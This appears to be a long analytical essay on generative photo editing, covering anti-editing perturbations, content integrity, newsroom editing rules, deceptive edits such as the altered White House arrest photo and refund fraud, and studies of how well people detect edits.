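The low edit success rates for VETO depend on the protected file reaching the editor unchanged. Grebe and colleagues also tested photos that had been compressed and resized, as they would be when uploaded to a social network. At ε = 4, edits of these photos succeeded as often as edits of unprotected ones. They recovered some protection by designing the perturbation to work on randomly altered copies of the photo. This reduced edit success to 55% of the unprotected rate at ε = 8 and 16% at ε = 16, but the stronger version distorts the photo far more. Deliberate attempts to remove the protection are even harder to withstand. For someone who mainly wants to protect pictures on social media, the weakness to compression and resizing is more serious than any difference between the methods in the table.

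The owner also needs the editor's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI do not publish for their hosted tools. *DiE-VL* (2026) avoids this requirement by using a separate vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. It disrupts how that model represents the photo and the instruction. Grebe and colleagues mention MIRAGE, which alters a photo so that a hosted service's own moderation refuses it. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes GuardDoor, which builds part of the protection into the toolmaker's encoder, but an attacker can choose an editor without it.

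Protection designed for one editor also works on some others. Perturbations calculated for one version of FLUX.2 reduced the share of edits that succeeded on four related versions from 67–77% to 1–6%. To cover FIBO-Edit as well, Grebe and colleagues calculated a single perturbation against both editors. At ε = 12, 2% of edits succeeded on FLUX.2 and 8% on FIBO-Edit. A photo may stay online for decades, but its owner can calculate a perturbation only against editors that already exist.

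Like a hosted editor, a perturbation cannot distinguish edits made with consent from those made without it. On VetoBench's harmless tasks, human raters judged 94% of edits to unprotected pictures successful on both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. When VETO protected the pictures, the success rate fell to 9% on FLUX.2 and 33% on FIBO-Edit. The woman preparing for chemotherapy could get around this by sending her sister the unprotected original. This is a crude form of permission, since only people she trusts receive a file they can edit, but it does not limit what they do with it.

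Photographs already online have no such protection, and the person who needs it often does not control the file. All four people in the wedding photograph have a copy, so Lena can still edit hers even if Karl protects his.

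## Which edits change what a photograph shows

Karl's consent affects whether Lena's edit wrongs him, but even if he agreed to it, the edited wedding photograph would no longer show that he had been a guest.

*Content integrity* is the degree to which a photograph still shows what was in front of the camera, in the respects people rely on. It depends on how the picture compares with the scene, not on anyone's motives. Lena's edited picture would be equally inaccurate about who attended whether she erased Karl out of spite, by accident or with his consent. Whether she misleads anyone with it is a separate question that depends on how she presents it.

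### Why people trust photographs

A drawing of Karl at the wedding would prove very little, but most people would accept a photograph. Philosophers disagree about why.

In *Transparent Pictures*, Walton (1984) held that photographs are "transparent", meaning that someone who looks at a photograph of a dead grandmother literally sees her, much as a driver sees a lorry in a mirror. He pointed to several similarities between photographs and ordinary sight. If the grandmother had been smiling instead of frowning, the photograph would have looked different without anyone having to notice the smile or choose to show it. A realistic painting would have looked different only if the painter had done both. People also confuse things in photographs, as they do in life, because the things look alike.

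*Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton's reply to the philosopher Edwin Martin, restates Martin's objection that footprints and earthquake recordings are produced as mechanically as photographs, yet nobody sees the walker or the earthquake through them. Walton's similarity condition may answer this, since people are unlikely to mistake a seismograph's wavy line for an earthquake.

In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin object that photographs, unlike sight, carry no information about where an object is in relation to the viewer. If a carnation moves relative to the person looking at it in a mirror, the reflection changes. But the photograph of the grandmother stays the same wherever someone carries it. They therefore conclude that the viewer does not see her.

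Cohen and Meskin explain trust in photographs differently. A thermometer carries information about a room because a reading of 72°F makes it more probable that the room is at 72°F. A photograph carries information about how things looked in the same sense, and does so without showing where they were relative to the viewer. This makes it useful when nobody can go and look. To trust a picture, people must also recognise it as belonging to a kind they believe is reliable. They recognise photographs this way, and perhaps the drawings in bird guides, but not painted portraits, even though a portrait may be just as accurate. Cohen and Meskin stress that this trust depends on how people have used photographs in the past, so it could change.

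This account has critics too. Moon (2018), in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, argues that information about location is not what separates seeing an object from looking at its photograph. Cavedon-Taylor imagines a world where people take photographs but do not treat them as sources of visual information. Replying in *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, Cohen and Meskin agree that photographs would still have some value there, but argue that a source is more valuable when people can recognise it as reliable.

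Whether anyone literally sees the grandmother matters little for editing, because on both accounts the picture must depend on the scene. Generative editing weakens that dependence. Suppose Karl's body completely hid a small crack in the wall behind him. The wall that the editor paints in his place will look the same whether or not the crack existed. In Cohen and Meskin's terms, the new patch carries no information about that part of the wall beyond what the rest of the picture already provides. But it still looks like part of a photograph, so viewers are likely to trust it as much as the rest.

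A generative editor is arguably as mechanical as a camera, since nobody decides what each brick it generates should look like. So a mechanical process is not enough to make a picture trustworthy; what the picture shows also has to depend on what was in the scene.

### Pixels, content and evidence

The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to content integrity. Suppose a driver contests a parking fine with a photograph of his car beside a sign that bans parking from 8 a.m. Changing the 8 to a 9 might alter 1,500 of the photograph's 12 million pixels, but it would make an illegal stop at 8:30 look legal. Replacing the grey sky with a blue one might alter four million pixels without affecting the dispute.

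An edit can change a photograph's pixels, its recognisable content, or the evidence it provides for what someone is using it to prove. Saving a picture as a smaller file changes nearly every pixel but usually nothing a person would recognise. The new sky changes recognisable content but not the evidence about the parking. The altered digit changes all three.

The same sky would matter a great deal to an insurer using the photograph to decide whether the road had been wet. A photograph can therefore have high integrity for one purpose and low integrity for another. Abell, another philosopher, notes that people shopping on eBay study photographs for flaws that a drawing might leave out. A seller who puts a watch against a plain white background has changed most of the picture, but a buyer loses nothing if the scratch on the glass is still visible. The seller should check that the scratch is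 still there, because the editor may have changed the watch too.

Tying a photograph's integrity to its use has a drawback because the use can change. A mother who edits the mess out of a kitchen in a family snapshot may find the picture used five years later in a custody case, where the court wants to know what state the kitchen was in. She could not have foreseen this when she edited it. Keeping the original would solve her problem, but a newspaper cannot send the original to every reader.

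### Where newsrooms draw the line

News organisations mostly avoid the problem by regulating the edit itself, regardless of how readers may later use the picture. The Associated Press's published standards, *Telling the Story*, allow cropping, conversion to greyscale, removal of sensor dust and scratches, normal corrections of tone and colour, and dodging and burning (lightening or darkening parts of a picture). Photographers may make only the minimum changes needed for clear and accurate reproduction. They may not otherwise alter any element digitally, even to blur a background or correct red eye. The agency also forbids its staff to use generative AI to add or remove anything.

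These limits are older than AI. In 1990, when electronic editing was replacing the chemical darkroom, the Associated Press noted in a memo (reprinted by Nieman Reports) that journalists had long accepted burning and dodging. It warned that vague new terms such as "enhancement" could blur the limits.

An edit changes what a photograph shows when it adds, removes or rearranges something. This is *alteration*, as distinct from *adjustment*, which changes how clearly the picture shows what the camera recorded. For *Integrity of the Image*, Campbell (2014) asked news organisations in several countries about their standards. Every one that replied considered adding or removing content unacceptable manipulation in news and documentary pictures, although he cautioned that his conclusion depended on how many had responded.

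The US National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) puts more weight on the effect of an edit. Under its code, as quoted in CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, editing should preserve the integrity of a picture's "content and context", and journalists must not manipulate images in ways that can "mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". In January 2026, the association restated its opposition to misleading manipulation after the White House posted an arrest photograph with a changed facial expression, according to PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026).

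Adjusting a photograph's tones can alter what it shows. Darkening a background until a person in it disappears removes that person from the picture, just as erasing them would. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, the 2026 rules for a major photojournalism contest, treats the two methods differently. The rules exclude any picture with added, moved or removed content, but a jury decides whether heavy changes of colour and tone hide too much.

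Some photography contests judge edits by where the new pixels come from. CAPA's *AI Summary* (2026), a list of approved software for Canadian photo competitions, permits the "AI Remove" tool in Photoshop Elements but bars "Generative Fill" because it adds synthetic pixels. This rule makes sense for a contest that rewards photographers' own work, but it is a poor test of content integrity, because removing a person from a picture misrepresents the scene equally with either tool.

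A case from the Iraq War shows the weakness of that test even better. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* fired the photographer Brian Walski for merging two pictures of British soldiers and Iraqi civilians, taken seconds apart, to improve the composition. His camera had recorded both pictures, but the moment in the combined picture never happened.

### Cropping, blurring, sharpening and tidying

Cropping counts as adjustment under both the Associated Press and World Press Photo rules. It leaves the rest of the picture as accurate as before, but it can remove information that matters. If a photographer crops a picture of a half-empty hall to the three full rows at the front, anyone who relies on it to judge the turnout will get the wrong answer. The NPPA's concern with context is a better guide to such cases than a list of permitted tools.

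An Associated Press photographer who digitally blurred a bystander's face would break the agency's rules, but for most purposes the edit does little damage to the photograph's integrity. The blur hides a face without putting anything false in its place, and viewers can see that somebody stood there. The blur matters only if someone needs the picture to establish who was present. For a family posting holiday photos, blurring a stranger who never agreed to appear may be considerate. Replacing her face with a generated one would also protect her privacy, but the picture would then show a person who was not there.

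The Associated Press allows more editing in graphics than in photographs. Its designers may cut a person's head out of a photograph and place it on a neutral background with a company logo, if the result clearly looks like a graphic. This fits Cohen and Meskin's account, because people who recognise an image as a graphic do not trust it as they would a photograph.

Sharpening a blurred face with AI is closer to alteration than to adjustment. Suppose the face of a guest at the back of a wedding photograph is only 12 by 12 pixels. Ignoring colour, the file contains 144 brightness values for it. A tool that enlarges the face to 240 by 240 pixels has to supply 57,600 values, and most of the fine detail must come from patterns it learned from other pictures. Many different faces would look the same at 12 by 12 pixels, and the tool shows one plausible candidate.

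World Press Photo bars AI enlarging tools because they introduce new information, but it allows limited use of noise-reduction software. CAPA, by contrast, lists one "AI Super-Resolution" tool as safe. The invented detail may do no harm in a wedding album, but a sharpened face would be worse for the police than a blurred one, because it looks like better evidence of who the person was when it isn't.

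Removing litter from a beach photograph is alteration under the news rules. The World Press Photo rules list small objects among the things entrants may not remove. iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography* describes a similar case, which the NPPA uses as an example of unethical editing. A *Toledo Blade* photographer removed a pair of legs from the lower right of a picture before the paper published it in 2007. He lost his job for doctoring 80 images.

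Outside news, whether an edit changes what a photograph shows depends on how the photograph is used. Removing a crisp packet from a couple's engagement photo doesn't affect anything their friends rely on the picture for, but a hotel that removes the same packet from a photo on its website hides something guests want to know about the beach. The newsroom rule is too strict for the couple, but an editor can enforce it by comparing the published picture with the original, without guessing how each reader might use the picture.

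### What people change in their own photographs

*I'm happy even though it's not real*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2026, gives some idea of what people want from their own pictures. For the study, researchers in Sydney asked six women and six men to bring three personal photographs each, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. The participants edited the photographs by typing requests to a version of FLUX.1 Kontext.

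For each photograph, the researchers asked whether the participant would change anything for four purposes, which were to reflect how they had felt at the time, to share the memory with others, to display the picture on a wall or in an album, and to match what they remembered. This gave participants 144 chances to edit. They skipped 39 and made 133 requests across the other 105, each of which produced an edited picture. The researchers then held interviews of about 45 minutes.

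Participants asked to change the surroundings in 62 requests and people in 54, and the rest concerned text or overall qualities such as brightness. They added things to the surroundings 23 times and extended the scene nine times. They were more cautious with people, and 38 of those 54 requests adjusted something already there, such as clothing or an expression. Nine of the 12 participants said changes affecting someone's identity were unacceptable.

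Participants also rated how real each result looked on a five-point scale, where 3 meant as real as the original. Edits to surroundings averaged 4.16, edits to people 3.30 and edits to faces 2.80, so edited backgrounds tended to seem more real than the original photographs. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day that looked overcast in her picture, so she added sunshine, which probably made the picture a worse record of the weather. Participants were comparing the pictures with their memories, so a picture can be rated highly for "realness" and still have low content integrity.

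The ratings also do not show that backgrounds are safe to change. One participant asked the tool to remove a crowd, and it also removed a distinctive pier. She was briefly unsure which of two places the picture showed. She had relied on the pier to recognise the location, perhaps without realising it until the pier was gone.

The evidence that people protect faces is also weaker than it looks. Participants asked for changes to faces 16 times, so they did not rule out editing faces from the start. Half of the 16 requests that failed outright concerned people, and participants complained that the tool handled people badly, though two liked the smiles it gave them. Some of the dislike of altered faces may therefore reflect this tool's poor edits, and a better tool could reduce it.

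The study was small and took place at a university, with one editor and only participants who lived in Australia. The researchers prompted people to consider changes, so the counts do not show how often anyone edits photographs at home. Participants might also have different limits for news pictures.

### Faces that change without a request

Several participants received changes they had not asked for. One wanted the tool to open a car door, but it also moved the steering wheel from the right, where it usually is in Australia, to the left. Three Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles that replaced their own. One said, "It doesn't feel like my own smile." Similarly, the tool Smith (2026) used in *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo* also changed her face. These changes are examples of the over-editing that He and colleagues described, and they reduce content integrity.

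Edits that remove detail matter most when the detail is part of who someone is. Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes her skin grow too fast and blister easily. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (October 2026) describes how a picture of her in a workplace newsletter no longer showed her redness or the hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange images. Morgan said the edit could "eradicate" years of hospital appointments and bullying in seconds.

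Canva, a design software company, said that it does not automatically retouch photographs and was looking into the case. Nobody has confirmed what smoothed Morgan's skin. Whether the cause was an AI model, a setting or a colleague's mistake, the picture in the newsletter lacks integrity because it shows skin that she does not have.

BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, with the instruction "make this person normal". In the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini also refused to edit a second photograph, but ChatGPT and Grok edited it. The tests used too few pictures, and the results were too inconsistent, to show how often any of these tools would remove visible differences.

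The tests differ from Morgan's case because the testers asked for a change. But the word "normal" does not mention scars, so the result depended on how the tools depict a normal person. The tools left clothing and hair unchanged in the initial test, so the change was not the general drift that comes from regenerating a whole picture, and a mask around the face would not have prevented it. Jaymie Thomas, co-founder of AI Wales, told the BBC that such tools are more likely to reproduce patterns that appear often in their training material. That would fit the lighter skin that Seo and colleagues found in edited portraits, but it is only a possible explanation for what happened to Morgan.

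World Press Photo would have disqualified Morgan's picture because its rules forbid removing physical marks from a person's face or body. Few workplace newsletters have such a rule or someone who compares the final layout with the original photographs. Colleagues who know Morgan could spot the mistake, but a new employee who had seen only the newsletter would have no reason to doubt the picture.

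## When an edited photograph deceives its viewers

A new employee who has seen Rhiannon Morgan only in the newsletter will probably believe that she has smooth skin. The belief is false, but it is not obvious that anyone deceived the employee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. Under this definition, if a faulty tool smoothed Morgan's skin and nobody noticed, the picture only misled the employee. Some philosophers hold that people can also deceive by accident.

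Whether the poster meant to mislead matters for deciding whom to blame, but viewers end up with the same false belief either way. A *deceptive edit* is therefore one presented in a way that is likely to give viewers a false belief about what happened or what exists, whatever the poster intended.

### Lying, misleading and not caring

Lying is traditionally defined as making a statement to someone that one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive only counts as deception if it succeeds. Deception also does not require a statement. For example, an unmarried man can deceive people by wearing a wedding ring.

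In August 1997, the British newspaper *The Mirror* ran a front-page picture of Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed that someone had altered to make them look about to kiss, although Fayed had been facing another way. In *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019), the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn argues that this was a lie because the newspaper committed itself to something it believed to be false. The case makes it hard to accept that statements need words or other conventional signs, which would mean that nobody can lie with a photograph alone.

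He compares it with a man who wants to hide his plan to go to a party and says only "I have to work late". If challenged, the man can truthfully, if pedantically, reply that he never said he wasn't going. *The Mirror* did not have that excuse, because it had shown the couple face to face. A newspaper would mislead its readers by implication if it printed an unedited photo of two people facing each other to suggest that they were talking when they were not.

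In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023) asked 623 people to judge cases of insincere communication and found that the everyday use of "lie" seems to cover pictures.

Some people who post false pictures neither believe nor disbelieve them. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) covers what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, in which someone mainly wants to get an audience to do something and does not care whether what they say is true. Someone who reposts a doctored photograph for clicks without checking it fits this description. Whether this is also deception depends on the definition. Thomas Carson's definition requires only that the deceiver intentionally causes a false belief that they do not hold themselves.

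### A test in four steps

Four questions help to decide whether an edit is deceptive, how much that matters and who is to blame:

1. **Setting:** What do the place, the caption and the style of the picture lead viewers to assume?
2. **False belief:** What untrue thing are they likely to believe as a result?
3. **Reliance:** Does that belief bear on something they rely on the picture for?
4. **Responsibility:** Did the person who posted it intend the false belief, or should they have foreseen it?

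An edited photograph is deceptive if the setting in which it appears makes viewers likely to form a false belief. How serious the deception is depends partly on how much viewers rely on the photograph, and how much blame the poster deserves depends partly on what they should have foreseen. Considering foresight goes further than the traditional definition of deception, which requires intent, but without it a careless poster could escape criticism by saying that they meant no harm.

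The question about setting draws on Flattery and Miller's idea of a "factual context", a setting where many people are likely to expect the facts. A historical novelist who invents a conversation is not being dishonest, because readers do not expect a transcript.

People who post the same picture can differ in how responsible they are. In *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Tobias Flattery imagines Doug, who fakes a video of a politician laughing at racist jokes, and Hank, who believes the video and shares it. Both spread a false belief, but only Doug is dishonest. Hank might still be careless if the source was obviously doubtful.

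Flattery also argues that disclosing a fake does not automatically make it honest. Someone who puts a notice in the closing credits can foresee that many viewers will never see it, so a label counts in the poster's favour only if viewers are likely to notice it.

### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 22 January 2026, US federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest during a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. One of the church's pastors is a local Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photo of the arrest on X that morning, in which Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression. About 30 minutes later, the White House posted what appeared to be the same photo, except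 that she was distressed, with tears running down her face. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version.

Nothing on the picture disclosed the change. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* called it highly realistic and noted that viewers could detect the edit only by comparing the two versions. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told CBS News that someone had probably used AI, although The Intercept (2026) got conflicting results from Google's watermark detector.

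The setting encouraged viewers to take the image as a factual record. The picture appeared on an official government account and showed a real arrest from the same day, and its all-caps caption named Levy Armstrong and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". Regular followers knew that the account also posted AI-generated pictures, but Huamani (2026) describes the earlier ones as cartoonlike in the Associated Press report *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*.

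Viewers were likely to believe, falsely, that Levy Armstrong had sobbed when agents arrested her. Her husband filmed the arrest, and Brook and Raza (2026) report in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that she did not appear to cry at any point in more than seven minutes of video. When she asked an agent not to record her, he replied that the recording would not go on Twitter and added, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

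The altered photo may also have misled viewers about her appearance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that her face seemed darker in it, and IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo* quotes her as saying "They darkened my skin". It is unclear whether someone asked for that change or it came from over-editing, but anyone who compared the result with the original before posting it could have seen the difference.

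People relied on the photograph to learn how a woman in government custody had behaved, and the edit made her look hysterical when she had been composed. Jordan Kushner, one of her lawyers, said the White House was "prejudicing the potential jury pool". Crying is not evidence of guilt, so the effect on a verdict might be small, but jurors also form impressions of a defendant's character.

The White House did not deny the edit. When CBS News asked about it, the press office sent a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, who wrote: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." That reply does not prove that anyone intended viewers to think the tears were real, but anyone who adds realistic tears to a news photograph should foresee that some people will. IBTimes UK's *The White House Got Caught Photoshopping Tears Onto An Activist's Face* (2026)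 reports that the picture was still up on Friday afternoon. By then, the White House had received many comments and press questions about the edit, so it could no longer claim that it had not considered the risk.

### Was it satire?

Dorr's word "meme" suggests a serious defence, which is that the tears expressed an opinion about Levy Armstrong and did not report what she did. Political ridicule works by distortion, and a label that explains the joke often ruins it. If every exaggerated picture had to be literally true or carry a warning, officials and platforms could use that rule to suppress jokes they disliked, including jokes about themselves. Almost any satire also fools somebody, so it seems unfair to judge it by its most gullible reader. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant quoted by Huamani, said that people who spend a lot of time online would "instantly recognize it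 as a meme".

This defence works when viewers can tell which part is exaggerated. They know that a drawing of a minister as a pig doesn't show what he really looks like. A White House cartoon of Levy Armstrong flooding the street with her tears would have expressed the same scorn without misleading anyone. In the altered photo the White House posted, the exaggeration was a believable expression on her face, which a reasonable viewer could take as real. David Rand, who studies information science at Cornell University, called the purpose of the altered photo "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoonish images.

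Henry's account weakens the defence. He added that grandparents might not recognise the picture as a meme and might ask their children about it "because it looks real". He seemed to regard this as an advantage, since it would get more people talking about the post. If even an admirer of the White House's social media team expected the confusion, the team should have too.

The press office wanted people to believe its other pictures. When NOTUS asked about photographs of detained immigrants that President Trump had shown reporters that week, a spokesperson insisted that they "were not digitally altered". An office that relies on the public to trust its pictures of some detainees cannot reasonably expect everyone to treat a realistic picture of another detainee as fiction.

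An edited photograph can still deceive viewers if its maker calls it a joke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a con artist in a cheap bar who says in a joking tone that he is a billionaire, hoping his victim will believe him. If the victim does, the con artist has deceived him despite the joking tone.

The censorship argument is stronger as an objection to banning such pictures. Flattery and Miller point out that an act can be dishonest without being wrong overall, and an edit can likewise be deceptive without being illegal. Someone can believe that the government deceived people with this edit and still worry about giving courts the power to punish political images.

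### Altered paparazzi pictures

In autumn 2026, accounts on X posted altered photographs of celebrities, apparently to earn money. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Dupré, 2026) found that many of the accounts were verified, which makes them eligible for payments from X when their posts spread widely. On 2 November, one account posted pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus looking alarmingly thin and blamed her divorce. A week later, it posted pictures of her looking several sizes larger and asked how her body had changed so fast. The second set was made from an old photograph of the actress Lena Dunham, with Cyrus's face in place of hers.

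Other edits were smaller. One replaced the water bottle in Billie Eilish's hand with a cigarette, and another put a cigarette in the hand of a celebrity couple's 14-year-old daughter. Tech Times UK's *Fake AI Photos of Callum Turner With Dua Lipa* (2026) describes pictures of the actor Callum Turner walking through New York without a shirt, although he was fully dressed in the originals. These edits are sexualised as well as deceptive because they undress him without his consent.

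A paparazzi photograph interests people because a photographer was there, so gossip readers can believe the picture even when they distrust the caption. They may not expect much accuracy from the story, and some probably doubted the one about Cyrus's divorce. An edited picture is also easier to believe when it keeps most of the original. The altered pictures of Harry Styles, for example, preserved his tattoos.

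Few viewers rely on knowing whether Turner wore a shirt, so being wrong about it does them very little harm. The deception is more serious for the celebrities depicted, especially when the pictures suggest illness, infidelity or drinking during pregnancy.

Anyone who made the edits is clearly responsible, since they had seen the originals. Someone who only copied the edited pictures may not have known they were false. But someone who runs an account that shows the same woman looking starved one week and much heavier the next is at best indifferent to the truth, and profits if people believe the pictures.

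### Damage photographs and refunds

When a buyer edits a photo of a durian to add mould, the photo shows no person whose consent could be sought, but the seller can still lose money. The refund form requires a photograph as evidence, and the seller assumes that it shows the goods as they arrived, as the buyer intends.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who worked for online merchants or shopping platforms in China. The interviewees described photos edited to show mouldy durians, cracked shoes and a neatly snapped phone case, and others in which red products were recoloured pink so that the buyer could claim to have received the wrong item. One merchant found the same altered photo in claims against four shops. Such edits are profitable because many platforms refund cheap or perishable goods without asking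 for them back. A platform worker said that claims of up to 20 yuan (under $3) were basically approved at once.

The interviewees also described buyers who ripped clothes or broke mirrors before photographing them. Those photographs have high content integrity because they accurately show the damage, but they deceive the seller about how it happened.

Some cases have stronger evidence than a merchant's suspicion. *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) describes a buyer who received eight live crabs, sent pictures and videos of six dead ones and got a refund of 195 yuan. The seller noticed that one video showed two males and four females, while another showed three of each. Police in Guangzhou confirmed that the buyer had made a synthetic video and detained the buyer for eight days. The crabs may have been generated from scratch, but Lu reports in the *South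 China Morning Post* that other shoppers photographed the fruit they had received and asked AI to make it look mouldy.

Western retailers report similar attempts. According to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), the bedding company Boll & Branch received photographs of torn sheets, one with an AI watermark. Staff asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and got no answer. The bag maker Bogg received a photograph of twisted straps, then the same photograph with a rip added.

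Forter, which sells fraud prevention, makes much larger claims. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports Forter's finding that AI-generated damage claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse, and Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* (2026) gives further figures. The table compares the available numbers.

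| Figure | Who supplied it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of cases a month | Bogg, in Modern Retail | Suspected AI damage photos at one retailer |
| About 14% of retail returns | A trade body and a returns company, in Modern Retail | Fraudulent returns of every kind |
| 57% of surveyed merchants | An industry report, in Zhang and colleagues | Merchants who saw refund and policy abuse increase |
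| 15% rise in six months | Forter, in Home of Direct Commerce | Returns abuse |
| More than 80% of fraud attacks | Forter, in Home of Direct Commerce | Attacks on retailers that use AI |

None of these figures measures the share of refund photographs that buyers have edited. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate it, because interviews cannot supply a rate. Bogg's count comes closest to direct observation, but it covers one company and only the edits that staff noticed. Forter sees many more transactions but also benefits when retailers worry about fraud. The practice clearly exists in several markets, but its frequency is unknown.

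### Insurance, rentals, listings and dating profiles

Edited photographs can also deceive insurers, who often pay for damage to cars and homes after seeing only photographs, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026). Modern Retail gives an example from a company that insures parcels. A customer claimed that a pair of trainers worth more than $600 had arrived scuffed and stained. When the insurer asked for a video, the customer said that the box had contained glass and that the shoes were already in the bin. The customer's answer is suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone edited the photographs.

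Mondaq, a publisher of legal articles, lists accommodation services among the businesses affected by false damage claims. A landlord could add a burn to a photograph of a kitchen worktop to keep a tenant's deposit. The tenant's photograph from the day she moved out might then be her only defence.

In Flattery and Miller's example, a dishonest car salesman paints over a rusty roof and thereby communicates something false about the car without saying a word. An estate agent who edits damp patches out of a photo of a bedroom does the same to people deciding whether to rent the flat. Adding a sofa to a photo of an empty room is less serious if viewers can see that the furniture is only a suggestion. But if the agent makes the sofa too small, the room looks bigger than it is, and someone may rent a flat that cannot hold their furniture.

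People expect dating photos to flatter, so slightly whitening one's teeth is unlikely to mislead anyone about anything important. But a man of 58 who makes himself look 40 can expect people to agree to meet him because they are wrong about his age. He could also use an open-frame edit to put himself on a mountain he has never climbed. That picture would also imply that he is a keen climber, which might matter more than the false location to someone looking for a walking companion.

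### When everyone in the picture agreed

The man with the dating profile is the only person in his photographs, and he consents to his own edits. Consent does not prevent deception in pictures of several people either. Suppose a gym photographs a trainer beside a client who has just finished a 12-week course and lost two kilos. Both agree to let the gym's owner use a generative editor to slim the client's waist and enlarge the trainer's muscles. They approve the result, and the owner posts it as an advertisement captioned "12 weeks with Sam".

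People expect good lighting and a flattering pose in an advertisement, but a caption about a course's results leads them to assume that the picture shows the client's actual body. If the owner has edited the photo to slim the client, viewers are likely to believe that the course works far better than it does, and some will pay for it as a result. The owner surely intends this, since there is little other reason to make that edit.

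Flattery argues that the consent of the people depicted often doesn't make a fake honest, because the fake still misrepresents facts to its audience. A client can let a business owner change her waist in a photo, but she can't give him permission to mislead his customers, because she can release him only from duties he owes to her.

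## How often edits go unnoticed, and what they do to belief

How many people a deceptive edit misleads depends on how often viewers spot it. Someone who notices that a gym has narrowed a client's waist, for example, is unlikely to pay for its course because of the picture. Experiments suggest that viewers often miss edits even when they are looking for them.

### Why a partial edit is hard to see

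Any part of a fully generated picture might reveal that software made it, such as a hand with six fingers, lettering that spells nothing or a glossy finish that people associate with AI. A partial edit leaves fewer places for such mistakes. If Lena removes Karl from the wedding photograph, the faces, clothes and flowers around where he stood still come from a real wedding, and a viewer who checks them may find nothing wrong.

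*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz that some 12,500 people played in August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time overall, but less than half the time on partial edits. To make these edits, the researchers picked an object in a real photograph, had one AI model describe it and had another generate a replacement from the description. Many edits therefore replaced an object with a similar one, so little looked out of place. The researchers warn that they did not balance the difficulty of pictures from different tools. Players also did worse than chance on wholly generated faces from an older kind of model. The results suggest that partial edits are harder to spot, but do not show how much harder.

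The difference in how hard partial edits and wholly generated images are to spot may also be shrinking as generators improve. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people a mix of genuine photographs of the kind used in consumer disputes, such as cracked screens and spoiled food, and wholly generated counterparts. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall. On pictures from the two strongest generators they were right only 48.5% and 51.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so partial edits can hardly be much harder to spot.

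### When everything outside the edit is genuine

Many editors slightly change the whole photograph, because their autoencoder compresses and rebuilds all of it. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether those small changes help people notice an edit. For each edited picture, they compared the editor's ordinary output with a version in which they had restored the original pixels outside the mask, a step they call Inpainting Exchange. The generated content was the same in both.

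The researchers then showed 20 pictures each to 153 people from 10 countries, who judged whether each one was real or AI-edited. Participants had no time limit and received no feedback. They were right about 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the ordinary edits and 56.2% of the edits with restored surroundings, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants seem to have noticed damage beyond the edit itself, especially to faces. On portraits where the edit did not touch the face, restoring the original pixels outside the edited area cut accuracy from 70.6% to 55.1%. On indoor scenes without faces, it made almost no difference (57.9% and 57.3%). Small edits were harder to spot than large ones whether or not the pixels were restored.

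Consent and detection conflict here. Pasting only the edited area into the original photo keeps Maya's and Tom's faces unchanged, but it also makes Karl's removal harder to notice. Common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can already preserve the surroundings this way, so users may make their edits harder to detect without meaning to.

The edits in the main benchmark came from older open models, and participants knew to look for edits. People scrolling through holiday photographs edited with current tools would probably notice fewer edits.

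### How much a viewer's suspicion is worth

The chance that a suspicious-looking photo has been edited depends partly on how common edited photos are. Suppose 1 photo in 20 is edited and a viewer does as well as the participants did with ordinary edits. She would flag 63.8% of edited photos (her hit rate) and 28.4% of genuine ones (her false-alarm rate).

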